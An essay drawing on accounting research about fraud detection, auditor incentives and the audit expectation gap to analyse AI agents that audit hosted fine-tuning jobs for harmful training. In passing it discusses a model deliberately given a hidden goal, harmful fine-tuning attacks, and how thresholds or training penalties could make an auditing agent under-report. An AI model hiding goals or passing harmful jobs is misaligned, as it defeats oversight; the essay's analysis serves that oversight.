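Suppose a partner in an accounting firm signs ten audits of large companies a year for 24 years. If about 10% of such companies are committing fraud at any time, as Dyck and colleagues estimated, 24 of the 240 audits take place during a fraud. If each fraud lasts two years, those 24 audits cover 12 frauds. About four of the 12 will be exposed, whether by the auditor or by someone else. At the rough detection rate of 3.5% per fraud, the partner has about a one in three chance of publicly exposing at least one in their career.

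The partner will think the eight clients whose frauds never surface are honest. If those clients showed any warning signs, the partner will conclude that such signs usually mean nothing. In a doctoral dissertation on fraud risk, *The Effect of an Intentional Strategy and Forming Expectations*, Simon similarly argues that auditors have few chances to learn which patterns reliably point to fraud.

Auditors learn about their false alarms much sooner than about the misstatements they miss. Auditors who suspect an honest client find out within weeks that they were wrong, and the mistake usually does them some harm. *Improving Experienced Auditors' Detection of Deception in CEO Narratives* (Hobson, Mayew and colleagues, 2017) argues that auditors therefore learn to avoid false alarms rather than to tell fraudulent companies from honest ones. It cites earlier evidence that auditors become more reluctant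 to act on suspicion as they gain experience.

### Partners who reviewed fraudulent companies

Johnson, Grazioli, Jamal and Berryman (2001) asked 24 partners from international accounting firms to review four cases each. All four described real companies that had committed fraud, but the partners did not know this. Hobson and colleagues summarise this experiment and an earlier one, and report that fewer than half of the partners found the fraud.

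A few partners succeeded consistently. Luck could explain one of them but probably not several. If every partner had a 40% chance on each case, the expected number with four out of four would be 0.6. Johnson and colleagues think the successful partners asked what the managers were trying to achieve and used the answer to interpret each inconsistency in the accounts. A computer program that followed this strategy found the frauds. When the researchers gave the program the mistakes that each partner had made, it reproduced 84 of the 96 results, though this is less impressive because they chose the mistakes after seeing the partners' answers. The experiment included no honest companies, so a partner who suspected every company would have had a perfect score.

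Simon tested whether auditors can learn the strategy. For example, a client might sharply raise its customers' credit limits without setting aside more money for unpaid bills. An auditor might treat that as an oversight, but one who remembers that the managers want to continue a run of rising profits may suspect them of selling to customers who can't pay. Auditors whom Simon prompted to make such links identified more of the risks relevant to the actual fraud, without listing more risks overall. Those who identified more of the relevant risks then chose more tests that would target the fraud.

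Without a prompt, auditors often just do more of the same tests. Emory Business' *How do audit seniors respond to fraud risk* (2012) describes an experiment with audit seniors, who run the daily work of an audit. When the risk of fraud was higher, they mostly enlarged their samples indiscriminately, and the larger samples were no better at uncovering fraud. But the seniors worked alone, and in a real audit a partner might have suggested a better test.

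### Checklists of warning signs

A checklist could pass on what other auditors have learned from known frauds. In 1989 Pincus gave some auditors a questionnaire listing warning signs and compared their judgements with those of auditors without it. According to Wood, in *The impact of decision aid use on the dilution effect*, the questionnaire made no significant difference in a case without fraud. In a case with fraud, the auditors who used it rated the risk lower than the others. Pincus suggested that they may have considered fewer relevant facts, or given reassuring facts the same attention as worrying ones.

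Wood investigated another explanation, which is that a checklist makes people treat irrelevant facts as reassuring. An auditor compares the client with a mental picture of a typical fraudulent company, and anything that doesn't fit the picture seems to count against fraud, even if it has nothing to do with fraud. In Wood's experiment, 140 audit seniors rated the fraud risk of an imaginary textbook publisher from 0 to 9. Some of them also read irrelevant facts, such as that the company had cut one of its 11 holidays. These were the average ratings:

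| Version of the company | Checklist, relevant facts only | Checklist, irrelevant facts added | No checklist, relevant facts only | No checklist, irrelevant facts added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High risk | 7.00 | 6.50 | 6.07 | 6.60 |
| Low risk | 5.58 | 4.82 | 5.61 | 5.37 |
| Difference | 1.42 | 1.68 | 0.46 | 1.23 |

Irrelevant facts lowered checklist users' ratings by an average of 0.63 points and had almost no average effect on the other auditors' ratings. Wood concludes that checklists can impair judgement. But checklist users also distinguished the high-risk company from the low-risk one more clearly, with or without the irrelevant facts (last row), which suggests a more favourable view of checklists. When all the facts were relevant, the checklist raised ratings of the high-risk company by almost a point, the opposite of what Pincus found. Both interpretations are uncertain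 because each average comes from only 15 to 20 auditors. The company was also imaginary, so nobody can say which ratings were right.

A checklist lists warning signs but doesn't show how much each should count, whereas a statistical model can weight them. Tseng and Chang (2006), in *Effects Of A Decision Aid For The Assessment Of Fraudulent Financial Reporting*, collected 45 audits with fraud and 206 without from accounting firms in Taiwan. Managers at the firms recorded which warning signs each client had shown, and a model that combined their answers assessed the risk of fraud better than practising auditors did. However, the managers were describing past audits, and knowing the outcomes may have influenced which signs they remembered. Tseng and Chang also cite a 1997 experiment by Eining and colleagues in which auditors who used an expert system, a program that guides the user through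 a decision, did better than all the others.

Egler and colleagues gave their auditing agent for fine-tuning jobs something like a checklist, with several questions to consider and a description of each score range, and left it to weigh the evidence. A provider could instead use a formula to compute the score from specific findings the agent records, such as how often the model gave harmful answers and whether a phrase recurred in the data. Fitting the formula would take hundreds of jobs whose correct classification is known, far more than the 13 in the experiment.

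### Listening to executives

Hobson and colleagues tested whether auditors can recognise a deceptive chief executive. Their 31 participants had an average of 24 years' experience, and most were current or former partners or directors. Each judged four companies from a set of ten, using basic financial statements and an excerpt of the chief executive answering analysts' questions. Five of the ten companies later restated their results in connection with fraud, an investigation or a lawsuit. The researchers told the auditors that half of the companies in the set were fraudulent.

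About half of the auditors also received a short note. It said that people who knowingly say something untrue tend to feel uncomfortable, and that this discomfort can help reveal deception. It did not explain how to recognise the discomfort. After the researchers removed three judgements because the auditor already knew about the fraud, 121 remained:

| | Without the note | With the note |
| --- | --- | --- |
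| Fraudulent companies flagged | 43% | 70% |
| Honest companies flagged | 17% | 28% |

The note clearly raised the detection rate. The false positive rate also rose, though the increase was not statistically significant. If both changes are real, the note led auditors to suspect fraud more often without making their suspicions more reliable. If these auditors judged 1,000 companies, 100 of them fraudulent, they would flag 43 fraudulent companies and 153 honest ones without the note, and 70 fraudulent companies and 252 honest ones with it. In both cases, about 22% of the flagged companies would be fraudulent.

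Other results suggest that the note did improve their judgement. In the excerpts from fraudulent companies, auditors with the note marked 32% of the sentences about the fraud as suspicious, while auditors without it marked 21%. Both groups marked about 15% of the remaining sentences.

But the note would probably help auditors less with an ordinary set of executives. The researchers chose eight of the ten companies because an earlier voice analysis had found clear signs of discomfort in the fraudulent executives and fewer in the honest ones. In a separate experiment, the note didn't help accounting students, who identified 47% of fraudulent companies with it and 50% without it.

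Research on lie detection in general gives conflicting figures. Journal of Accountancy's *Fraud research* puts the success rate of trained, experienced professionals at around 75%. Hobson and colleagues cite a review of many studies in which experts averaged less than 55%, when guessing would give about 50%. The lower figure is more credible because it combines many experiments, and *It's the deceiver, not the receiver* reports a similar average of 55.7% in one of its own experiments. That study also found that some speakers were consistently easier to read than others, but it found no reliable differences in skill between the people judging them.

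The few partners who kept finding fraud were doing a different task, so their success may not contradict this. They were checking whether a company's figures made sense given what its managers wanted, and people may be able to learn that skill even if they can't learn to judge a speaker's honesty.

A fine-tuning auditor usually has no executive to listen to, but the experiment is still relevant because a few sentences of instructions may have changed both the detection rate and the false positive rate. A provider that rewrites its agent's instructions should measure both rates again.

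### How many alarms would be right

In many of these experiments, at least half of the companies were fraudulent. Harmful fine-tuning jobs may be much rarer, and the rarer they are, the smaller the share of alarms that will be right. People understand this more easily when they can count cases. *Mitigating the dilution effect in auditors judgments using a frequency response mode* (Eilifsen et al., 2017) cites an experiment in which auditors reasoned better about fraud when they received information as frequencies, such as ten in 10,000, instead of probabilities.

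Suppose a provider audits 10,000 jobs, of which ten are harmful. At a detection rate of 56.2%, the agent flags about six of the ten. At a false positive rate of 1%, it also flags about 100 of the 9,990 harmless jobs. Only about 5% of its alarms are right. The result depends heavily on how many harmful jobs there are:

| Harmful jobs in 10,000 | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
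| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.6 | 100 | 0.6% |
| 10 | 5.6 | 100 | 5% |
| 100 | 56 | 99 | 36% |
| 1,000 | 562 | 90 | 86% |

In general, if p is the share of jobs that are harmful, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate, then

Pr(harmful | flagged) = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

When harmful jobs are rare, the false positive rate f matters much more than the detection rate d. Suppose again that ten jobs in 10,000 are harmful. Raising d from 56.2% to 100% would increase the share of alarms that are correct only from 5% to 9%, while cutting f from 1% to 0.1% would increase it to 36%.

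The false positive rate, f, is the less certain of the two measurements. The experiment is consistent with any rate from 0.03% to 5.4%. If ten of 10,000 jobs are harmful, the share of alarms that are correct could be anywhere from 1% to 65%.

For half of the alarms to be right, the agent could flag no more than about one harmless job in 1,800. If an agent raises no false alarms on n harmless jobs, its true false-alarm rate is probably below 3/n. To show that an agent is accurate enough, the provider would therefore need to test it on about 5,300 different harmless jobs without a false alarm, whereas Egler and colleagues had five.

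Even when few of its alarms are correct, the agent can narrow down the jobs that human experts need to examine. In the example with ten harmful jobs, it reduces 10,000 jobs to about 106, which experts could examine. If they recognise 90% of the harmful jobs and wrongly condemn 5% of the harmless ones, they will condemn about five of each, so about half of the jobs they condemn will be harmful. This assumes that the experts and the agent make unrelated mistakes. Running the same agent again would probably help less, because whatever made a harmless job look suspicious the first time would still be there.

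### How often real jobs are harmful

The real share of harmful jobs is unknown. Eight of the 13 jobs that Egler and colleagues tested were harmful, but they chose that mix to measure the agent, not to represent what customers submit.

A provider could try to work out the share from how often its agent raises an alarm. If q is the share of all jobs that the agent flags, then

p = (q − f) / (d − f)

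Suppose the agent flags 1.5% of all jobs, and we assume it catches 56.2% of harmful jobs and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. The estimated share of harmful jobs is then (1.5 − 1)/(56.2 − 1), or about 0.9%, which is roughly 90 in 10,000. But if the true false positive rate is 1.5%, every alarm could be false and the estimate falls to zero. The method therefore works only if harmful jobs are fairly common or the provider knows the false positive rate very precisely.

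Intensive audits of randomly chosen jobs would give a better estimate, but they would be expensive. If one job in 1,000 is harmful, a random sample of 1,000 would contain about one harmful job, with a 37% chance of containing none. A provider would need around 10,000 audits to find ten. It could reduce the cost by auditing a larger share of jobs in groups it considers riskier, such as those from new accounts, as long as it selects jobs at random within each group and corrects for the different sampling rates.

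Any estimate of the share of jobs that come from malicious developers may also go out of date, because those developers respond to the audit. That share could fall after a provider announces better checks, or rise after another provider tightens its own.

### Practising on known cases

A human auditor can use a practice case only once, because afterward they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes the same problem for people who investigate AI models. It adds that investigators differ in skill and that recruiting enough experts for statistically meaningful results is nearly impossible.

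An agent can begin every audit with no memory of the last one. A provider can run it on the same job 1,000 times, change one sentence of its instructions, and run it another 1,000 times. Accounting researchers have never been able to do anything like this with an audit partner.

The agent doesn't learn from such repetition, because the audits don't change its weights. The people who choose its instructions, tools and threshold gain the experience instead.

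They also learn more from new cases than from repeating old ones. Suppose the agent's detection rate varies from attack to attack with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. An average over eight attacks, with 20 audits of each, then has a standard error of about 11 points. Running 1,000 audits of each attack would still leave it at about 11 points, because nearly all of the error comes from the choice of attacks. Using 100 different attacks would reduce it to about 3 points.

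Another drawback of known cases is that the agent's training data may describe them. All eight attacks that Egler and colleagues used came from published research. For a model trained in 2026, the data may also describe the 2025 experiment itself. If that model did better on the same eight attacks, it would be hard to tell how much of the improvement came from better investigation and how much from recognising the attacks.

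Anthropic had a similar problem with its investigator, an agent that looks for a hidden goal in a specially trained model. The company developed and tested the agent on the same model, and warns that the results may be unrepresentative despite its precautions. It also cautions that behaviour planted by researchers may differ from the problems that real models develop.

A provider can partly avoid this by commissioning attacks that it never publishes, and by withholding some from the people who write the agent's instructions. The detection rate on those attacks would better predict how the agent will handle new ones. The provider would have to replace them regularly, because staff who see the results will gradually adjust the agent to them.

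Once the agent is in use, the provider gets the same lopsided feedback as an accounting firm. A customer will complain if the agent blocks a harmless job, but a customer who has obtained a harmful model will say nothing. If the provider changes the agent's instructions whenever somebody complains, the agent may gradually become less likely to raise alarms, as auditors seem to with experience. Planting a few known harmful jobs among the real ones each week would also give the provider regular feedback on what the agent misses.

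### Fixation and repeated audits

Auditing agents can settle on an early idea and neglect the alternatives. Anthropic found this when its investigator agent tried to uncover a model's hidden goal. The agent could talk to the model, search its training data and examine its internal activity, but single investigations succeeded only 13% of the time under realistic conditions.

The fine-tuning agent's scores vary between audits partly for the same reason, so repeated audits are valuable. When Anthropic ran many investigators in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose from 13% to 42%. Pooling ten audits also let the fine-tuning agent detect far more harmful jobs without raising more false alarms.

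The gain is smaller than it would be if the investigations were independent. Four independent attempts, each with a 13% chance of success, would succeed at least once 43% of the time, and ten would do so 75% of the time. So Anthropic's many investigators did about as well as four independent ones would if a correct answer from any of them were always chosen. Some of the investigators presumably made the same mistake, and in other cases a more popular wrong answer may have been chosen over the correct one.

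The hidden-goal test was also easier than a fine-tuning audit in one respect, because the model always had a hidden goal and the agent never had to consider that there might be nothing to find. In a fine-tuning audit, pooling could also strengthen a false suspicion. If nine agents see the same odd phrase in a harmless dataset, a reviewer may mistake their agreement for nine separate pieces of evidence.

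A provider could reduce fixation by giving each agent in a pool a different starting point. One could begin at the end of the dataset, another look only for codes, and a third try to show that the job is harmless. Egler and colleagues suggest encouraging their agent to continue for longer and giving it a better memory, which might also help. Memory matters because agents sometimes lose track of a long investigation in ways that a person would not, as Anthropic observed.

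## Who pays for the audit and who bears the cost of a false alarm

The company under audit usually chooses and pays the auditor, so an accounting firm that reports bad news can lose a client. This mainly discourages firms from reporting problems they already know about. Inside the firm, a junior auditor who spends extra hours on a suspicion that comes to nothing may get a poor evaluation, and fear of that discourages individuals from looking in the first place.

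### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The strongest causal evidence on client payment comes from factories. In the Indian state of Gujarat, plants with high pollution potential must submit a yearly environmental audit. They hire and pay the auditors, who visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and report to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment on 473 of these plants together with the regulator. They left 240 plants under the ordinary system and changed four things for the other 233:

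- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, about $900.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees per audit, depending on how closely their readings matched the repeat readings.

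Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also repeated readings at some of the ordinary plants. The published regression results imply these figures:

| | Plant hires the auditor | Assigned auditor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Readings above the legal limit, according to the colleges | 44.3% | 38.5% |
| Readings above the legal limit, according to the auditors | 15.5% | 33.1% |
| Gap, in percentage points | 28.8 | 5.4 |

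The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Auditors hired by the plants reported at most 35% of violations (15.5 out of 44.3), while assigned auditors reported at most 86%. Both percentages assume that every reported violation was genuine.

Lack of skill can't explain the difference, because some audit firms worked under both systems at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant the researchers had assigned to it than at a plant under the ordinary system. Under the ordinary system, plants paid an average of 24,000 rupees for an audit, less than Duflo and colleagues estimate it costs to take and analyse the samples. Many auditors had probably not taken all the readings they reported.

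Plants responded to the more honest reports by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants with assigned auditors than at the others. But the share of readings within the limit barely rose, because the reductions came from the dirtiest plants. The regulator threatened to close plants or cut off their power in over 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, and in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit. The average reduction also depends on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and it falls to 0.11 standard deviations when the top 1% of readings are capped.

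The experiment made all four changes at once, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped at the plants with assigned auditors when the accuracy bonus began, so the bonus probably helped. Duflo and colleagues doubt that higher fees alone would have helped much, because an auditor whom nobody checks can simply keep the extra money.

The experiment also has limited bearing on corporate fraud. A pollution auditor who takes a sample learns the true figure and then decides whether to report it, whereas a financial auditor looking at a good forgery may not know there is anything to report. Independent payment should make auditors more willing to disclose bad news, and perhaps to look harder for it, but it won't help them recognise a forged bank statement.

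### Rotation and fees in financial audits

Lawmakers have mostly let companies keep paying their financial auditors and have instead limited how long the relationship can last. In the US, the partner in charge of a public company's audit must change every five years. Since 2016, the European Union has required listed companies, banks and insurers to change the audit firm itself, usually after ten years at most. When the PCAOB raised the idea of compulsory firm rotation in 2011, most of the 684 letters it received opposed it, and in 2013 the House of Representatives passed a bill to forbid it.

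Supporters of rotation argue that a new auditor notices what the old one had stopped questioning, and that an outgoing auditor works harder knowing that a rival will soon see the results. Opponents reply that a new auditor may miss errors while still learning the business. An auditor who must soon leave also has less reason to learn about the client.

Both effects are plausible, and the evidence doesn't clearly favour either. *A structured literature review of empirical research on mandatory auditor rotation* (Florio, 2024) examined 128 studies. Favourable and unfavourable results were about equally common until 2015. Favourable ones have since become slightly more common in some regions, including Europe, but results still vary with the country, the research method and whether the firm or only the partner changes. *Fresh‐look effect of audit firm and audit partner rotations* (2024) supports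 changing the firm, and suggests that a new partner in the same firm may have less influence. However, it studied the key audit matters that auditors describe in their reports, not whether they found fraud. The Andersen experiment provides little evidence about routine rotation, because its forced changes of auditor came with unusual scrutiny.

Evidence from Gujarat suggests that rotation alone does little. The state's ordinary system already barred an audit firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, yet auditors still left out most violations. Rotation ends one relationship but lets the client choose the next auditor, so a reputation for leniency still helps a firm win clients.

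Studies of fees are just as mixed. UNSW BusinessThink's *Does client 'importance' affect audit partner independence?* describes a study of 2,939 Australian listed companies from 2003 to 2017, which found that audit quality was higher when a client supplied a larger share of the partner's audit fees. That is the opposite of what we would expect if auditors were more lenient with clients that pay them more. The researchers acknowledge that their measures of quality are noisy, and a partner may take more care with a prominent client because a failure there would be more embarrassing. *Non-audit service fees and financial reporting quality* pooled earlier studies of fees for other services, such as consulting, and found that higher fees went with worse reporting, although the studies differed considerably.

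The Australian result doesn't contradict the Gujarat experiment. It compares large clients with small ones, and all of them paid their own auditors. Auditors could be somewhat lenient with every client and still be strictest with the largest.

### Auditors who look and find nothing

Most warning signs have innocent explanations, and checking them takes time. Accounting researchers use the term "costly scepticism" for appropriate suspicion that used up time or goodwill but uncovered no misstatement. *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism* (Brazel, Jackson and colleagues, 2016) found that supervisors rated auditors lower when extra checks uncovered no misstatement than when they uncovered one, even though the auditors had behaved equally well. *Research Insights—Auditor Professional Skepticism Part I* (Schaefer and Brazel) adds that the difference remained when the supervisor had approved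 the checks beforehand.

In a follow-up, Brazel, Gimbar and colleagues (2019) found the effect again in three studies. They tried to remove it by recording in the budget file that the auditor had gone over budget because of a reasonable suspicion, but this didn't help.

Other researchers dispute that the lower rating is a penalty. Marshall, Mullis and colleagues ran two experiments that separated the decision to investigate from its result and from the extra hours. They also found higher ratings for auditors who uncovered a misstatement. But they concluded that supervisors were rewarding success, and that auditors who found nothing were not penalized, even if they went over budget.

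The disagreement matters because the two interpretations give auditors very different incentives. If a check has probability q of finding a misstatement, improves the auditor's evaluation by r when it does and worsens it by s when it doesn't, the check benefits the auditor only if

qr > (1 − q)s

When q, the chance that a check succeeds, is 5%, the reward for success has to be more than 19 times the penalty for failure to make the check worthwhile. If the penalty is zero, as Marshall and colleagues found, any chance of success is enough. Repeating the original experiment can't settle the disagreement, because both sides agree that success earns a higher rating than failure. Auditors' beliefs may matter more. *Do Rewards Encourage Professional Skepticism?* reports that the 2016 study also found that junior auditors expect their supervisors to react badly.

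Rewarding auditors for reasonable checks that find nothing, an obvious remedy, can make them less sceptical later. NC State's *Study Highlights Challenges of Encouraging Skepticism in Financial Statement Auditors* (2021) describes three experiments on this. In the first, 112 auditors with three to five years' experience reviewed a case containing a warning sign. The researchers told half of them that they had earlier received a reward for a check that found nothing, and those auditors were less likely to act on the warning sign. They seem to have regarded the reward as luck and decided not to risk another fruitless check.

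According to an earlier draft of the study, the client's sales were growing while other measures, such as its number of customers, were falling. The rewarded auditors recognised that a larger drop was more inconsistent with the sales figures, but it didn't make them more likely to investigate, and they were less willing to tell their manager about the most severe warning sign. Of the 112 auditors, 26% had never found a material misstatement in their careers, so they had little reason to expect that the next check would find one.

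The second experiment suggests that auditors learn this caution at work. Thirty-six practising auditors again became less sceptical after a reward, but 52 accounting graduate students became more sceptical. In the third experiment, 71 students paid more attention to warning signs if they learned that their supervisor consistently supported costly scepticism. A single bonus may therefore do harm where a consistent policy of supporting scepticism would help, although the evidence for the policy comes from students reading about an imaginary supervisor.

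Supervisors in a survey of 127 also rated costly scepticism more highly when they expected their own superiors to approve of it. *A Matter of Perspective* reports that supervisors gave higher ratings, too, if they first considered the junior auditor's point of view. NTU (2026) reports that, after a legal reform in the Netherlands, audit partners' careers increasingly depend on the quality of their audits, and that firms are introducing financial penalties for poor ones. These penalties raise the cost of missing a problem, but a partner who fears them could still mark down a junior for exceeding the budget.

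### A provider that audits its own customers

A provider of hosted fine-tuning has a more direct conflict of interest than an accounting firm because it audits the jobs it sells. When it rejects a job, it may lose the sale and whatever the customer would have paid to use the finished model. Its reputation also suffers if someone traces a crime to a model it released, but that damage may come months later or never, whereas a lost sale reduces revenue immediately.

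These costs affect the audit through the threshold. Suppose a provider receives 10,000 jobs, ten of them harmful, and its agent performs as Egler and colleagues' agent did with the full set of tools:

| Threshold | Harmful jobs caught | Harmless jobs blocked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score of 10 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Score of 9 or more | 5.6 | 100 |
| Lower, with 5% false positives | 6.0 | 500 |

Lowering the threshold from 10 to 9 catches five more harmful jobs and blocks 100 harmless ones, or 20 false alarms for each extra detection. Lowering it again causes about 1,000 false alarms for each extra detection.

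If a false alarm costs the provider $1,000, a threshold of 9 is worthwhile only if each missed harmful job costs it more than $20,000. If a harmful model does $100,000 of damage and the provider has to pay for all of it, the provider would choose a threshold of 9. If victims bear most of the damage and the provider loses only $5,000, it would raise the threshold to 10, and the detection rate would fall from 56.2% to 6.2%. The agent would be just as capable, and nobody at the provider would have to tell it to ignore anything.

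The exact figures depend on a single false alarm in 100 audits, so a real provider would face different tradeoffs. But a published detection rate means little unless the provider also discloses the threshold it uses, or at least its detection and false positive rates at that threshold.

A provider that blocks a harmless fine-tuning job doesn't bear the full cost of the false alarm. It might lose $200 in profit, while the customer loses $10,000 because a product launches late. After a scandal, a provider that ignores the customer's loss could block far too many jobs. A quick appeal to a human reviewer would reduce that loss, and having to compensate customers for wrongly blocked jobs would make the provider take the loss into account.

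A provider might also be tempted to raise the threshold for a company that spends millions of dollars a year, or to have a manager overrule the agent. The Australian study suggests that this isn't inevitable, since misuse by a large customer would attract more attention. The provider could still guard against it by giving the decision to staff whose pay doesn't depend on sales, and by recording every exception.

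Reputation should restrain a well-known provider more than an obscure one. Duflo and colleagues similarly argue that audit firms have more reason to protect their names when a few large firms make up the market. But they caution that recent American experience suggests even very concentrated markets can't keep reporting reliable without regulation.

### An agent without a career

If an auditing agent follows a suspicion for ten more turns and finds nothing, the provider pays for a little extra computing, but the agent doesn't risk a bad review or a lost promotion. In this respect, it should be easier to make an agent investigate thoroughly than to make a junior auditor do so.

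The provider can still recreate the problem by accident. A limit on turns works like an audit firm's time budget, which Schaefer and Brazel list among the pressures that reduce scepticism. Instructions to avoid bothering customers could have a similar effect.

A provider might train its next agent on past audits, rewarding it for each confirmed harmful job and penalising it for each false alarm. If harmful jobs are rare and the penalty is large, the agent would learn to give low scores even when the evidence justified concern. Human auditors may learn a similar reluctance from their own evaluations.

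A better method is to train the agent to estimate the probability that a job is harmful, and to penalise it by the squared error. If the agent reports probability s and the true probability is p, the average penalty is

p(1 − s)² + (1 − p)s²

This is smallest when s equals p. For a job with a 30% chance of being harmful, the agent does best by reporting 30%, even though the job is probably harmless. The provider separately decides how much risk justifies blocking a job. Egler and colleagues' agent instead scores the severity of the problem from 0 to 10, so a provider would have to add a probability to its report. The provider would also need jobs it knows to be harmful or harmless, because treating every undetected harmful job as harmless would teach the agent to miss similar ones.

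Human reviewers, unlike the agent, have careers that a false alarm could hurt. If the agent flags a major customer's job, an employee may have to delay it for a week while experts investigate. If the experts find nothing, the employee's manager may remember only the angry customer. The accounting research applies directly to that employee, and it suggests that occasional praise for caution won't be enough. Managers would have to judge the decision to investigate by the evidence available at the time, and do so consistently enough for staff to rely on it.

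### When the developer pays for the audit

A buyer or host of a submitted model may want an independent report on it. If the developer chooses and pays the auditor, the arrangement closely resembles Gujarat's ordinary system. The developer can take the model to several auditors and show only the most favourable report, so auditors who want repeat business have a reason to test lightly, even if nobody asks them to lie.

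A low price can be a sign that an auditor is skipping work. Gujarat's audits cost less than the measurements they were supposed to include. If repeating a training job costs $120, an auditor who charges $50 for a full verification probably isn't repeating it.

A regulator or an association of model buyers could adapt the Gujarat reforms. Developers would pay a flat fee into a common fund, the organisation running the fund would assign auditors at random, and a second auditor would repeat some of the audits. Repeat audits should work better for models than for factories, because a second AI auditor can test exactly the same weights. In Gujarat, the second reading typically came ten days after the first, and the plant's pollution could have changed in the meantime.

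But rewarding auditors for agreeing with each other would work badly if harmful models are rare. Over 40% of the readings at Gujarat's ordinary plants exceeded the limit, so an auditor who reported that everything was fine would soon be caught. If only ten of 10,000 submitted models are harmful, repeating 20% of the audits would cover about two of them. An auditor who approved every model without testing it would agree with a perfect second auditor in about 1,998 of 2,000 cases. The organisation would therefore have to submit harmful models of its own, disguised as ordinary ones, and pay auditors according to how many they found and how many harmless models they flagged.

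Developers could reasonably object to random assignment. They would have to give valuable weights to an auditor they hadn't chosen, and a general auditor might misjudge a specialised model, such as one trained on proteins. The organisation could address both concerns by making auditors work only on its own secure computers and by choosing at random among auditors with the right expertise. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than one year where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business.

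If large developers provide most of the fund's money and can withdraw, the organisation might face the same pressure as an auditor they paid directly. A compulsory fee would weaken that pressure, but a government would have to impose it.

Independent auditors also need somebody to act on their reports. Gujarat's dirtiest plants cut their pollution because the regulator could shut off their electricity. Plants slightly over the limit mostly didn't, because they faced little risk of serious punishment. A developer who can release a model despite a bad report has little reason to fix the model, even if the auditor is honest.

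## What a clean report is taken to mean

An auditor who gives a clean opinion claims only to have reasonable assurance that the financial statements contain no material misstatement. An investor who reads the opinion may conclude that the company has committed no fraud. Accountants use the term "expectation gap" for the difference between what the public thinks an audit delivers and what auditors deliver or are required to deliver.

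The term "expectations gap" dates from 1974, when Carl Liggio, general counsel of the accounting firm Arthur Young, compared the performance accountants expected of themselves with what users of accounts expected of them. *The Audit Expectations Gap* (Pierce and Kilcommins, 1996) recounts how official inquiries took up the idea. The American profession's Commission on Auditors' Responsibilities (the Cohen Commission) concluded in 1978 that the gap existed. In 1988, Canada's MacDonald Commission found that the public knew little about auditors' duties, but that most of what people expected was reasonable and achievable.

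### Dividing the gap into three

Liggio's definition left out the possibility that auditors do their existing job badly. In a doctoral thesis, *The audit expectation-performance gap and the role of external auditors in society* (Porter, 1990), Brenda Porter instead compared what society expects of auditors with how well people think auditors perform. To measure the gap, Porter sent a postal survey about auditors' duties to interest groups in New Zealand. Each duty on which auditors disappointed people belonged to one of three parts of the gap, and the answers provided an estimate of how much each duty contributed to the total. Pierce and Kilcommins give the shares that Porter published in 1993. The examples of duties below are illustrations, not items from the survey:

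| Part of the gap | Example | Share | Porter's remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unreasonable expectations: the duty doesn't fit the auditor's role or isn't worth its cost | Guaranteeing that a company will survive | 34% | Educate the public |
| Deficient standards: the duty is reasonable, but no rule requires it | Reporting a manager's theft to the police, where the law doesn't demand it | 50% | Extend the standards |
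| Deficient performance: the duty exists, but people think auditors perform it badly | Testing journal entries | 16% | Enforce the standards |

The 16% measures what people thought of auditors' work, which may differ from how often auditors broke the rules. The shares also depend on which duties the survey listed. If Porter had added several far-fetched duties, the unreasonable share would probably have risen without any change in auditing.

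### What people believe about fraud

The Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA), a professional body, surveyed 1,000 people in each of 11 countries for *Closing the expectation gap in audit* (2019). Only 34% chose the correct description of an auditor's role, with national figures ranging from 48% in Greece to 25% in the UK. The test was strict, because one of the wrong answers was that an auditor "verifies" that the accounts contain no material mistakes, whereas an auditor gives an opinion on whether they do.

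Other answers showed larger misunderstandings. More than half (55%) agreed that companies wouldn't fail if auditors did their job properly. And 35% expected auditors always to detect and report any fraud, which would include a shop assistant taking $50 from the till.

People who understood the auditor's role expected less of auditors. Among those who chose the correct description, 46% were content with the present duty, which is to look for material fraud while accepting that some will go undetected. Among those who thought an auditor verifies the accuracy of the accounts, 18% were content with it. This suggests that informing the public would reduce the demands on auditors, although the two groups may also differ in other ways. More than half of those who chose the correct description still did not choose the present duty.

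These questions are about what auditors should do, not how often they succeed. Someone can know that an audit has limits and still think auditors catch nine frauds in ten. A rough estimate for large US companies is that auditors publicly detect fewer than one in ten.

### Educating the public or raising standards

The profession's usual remedy has been to explain audits better. Pierce and Kilcommins tested how well this works on Irish business students, who completed a questionnaire at the start and end of an academic year. The questionnaire contained 86 correct and incorrect statements about the rules for auditors, including eight about fraud, illegal acts and errors. Each answer scored from 0 (best understanding) to 4 (worst), so a student who took no position on any statement would score 172 overall and 16 on those eight.

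| Students | Overall, start | Overall, end | Fraud, start | Fraud, end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First year, business | 172.5 | 166.9 | 18.2 | 16.9 |
| First year, accounting | 169.8 | 163.7 | 17.9 | 18.2 |
| Second year, one auditing module | 156.9 | 126.0 | 18.3 | 14.7 |
| Third year, no auditing | 129.8 | 127.0 | 14.9 | 12.9 |
| Third year, full auditing course | 116.0 | 86.6 | 12.6 | 9.9 |

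Auditing courses clearly improved students' understanding overall. Third-year students who took the full course improved by 29 points, while those who took no auditing improved by only 3. On fraud, students improved by 2.6 points with the course and 2.0 without it. The comparison is rough because the students on the course had chosen it and started with better scores. But even after a year of study, which few investors will ever undertake, fraud was still the duty they understood least.

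Critics think education is the wrong remedy. Sikka and colleagues (1992) argued that education lets the profession narrow the gap on its own terms. Gloeck and de Jager (1993) paraphrased the profession's message as "don't expect too much (but of course pay us well!)". Pierce and Kilcommins reply that this criticism ignores the expectations that are unreasonable.

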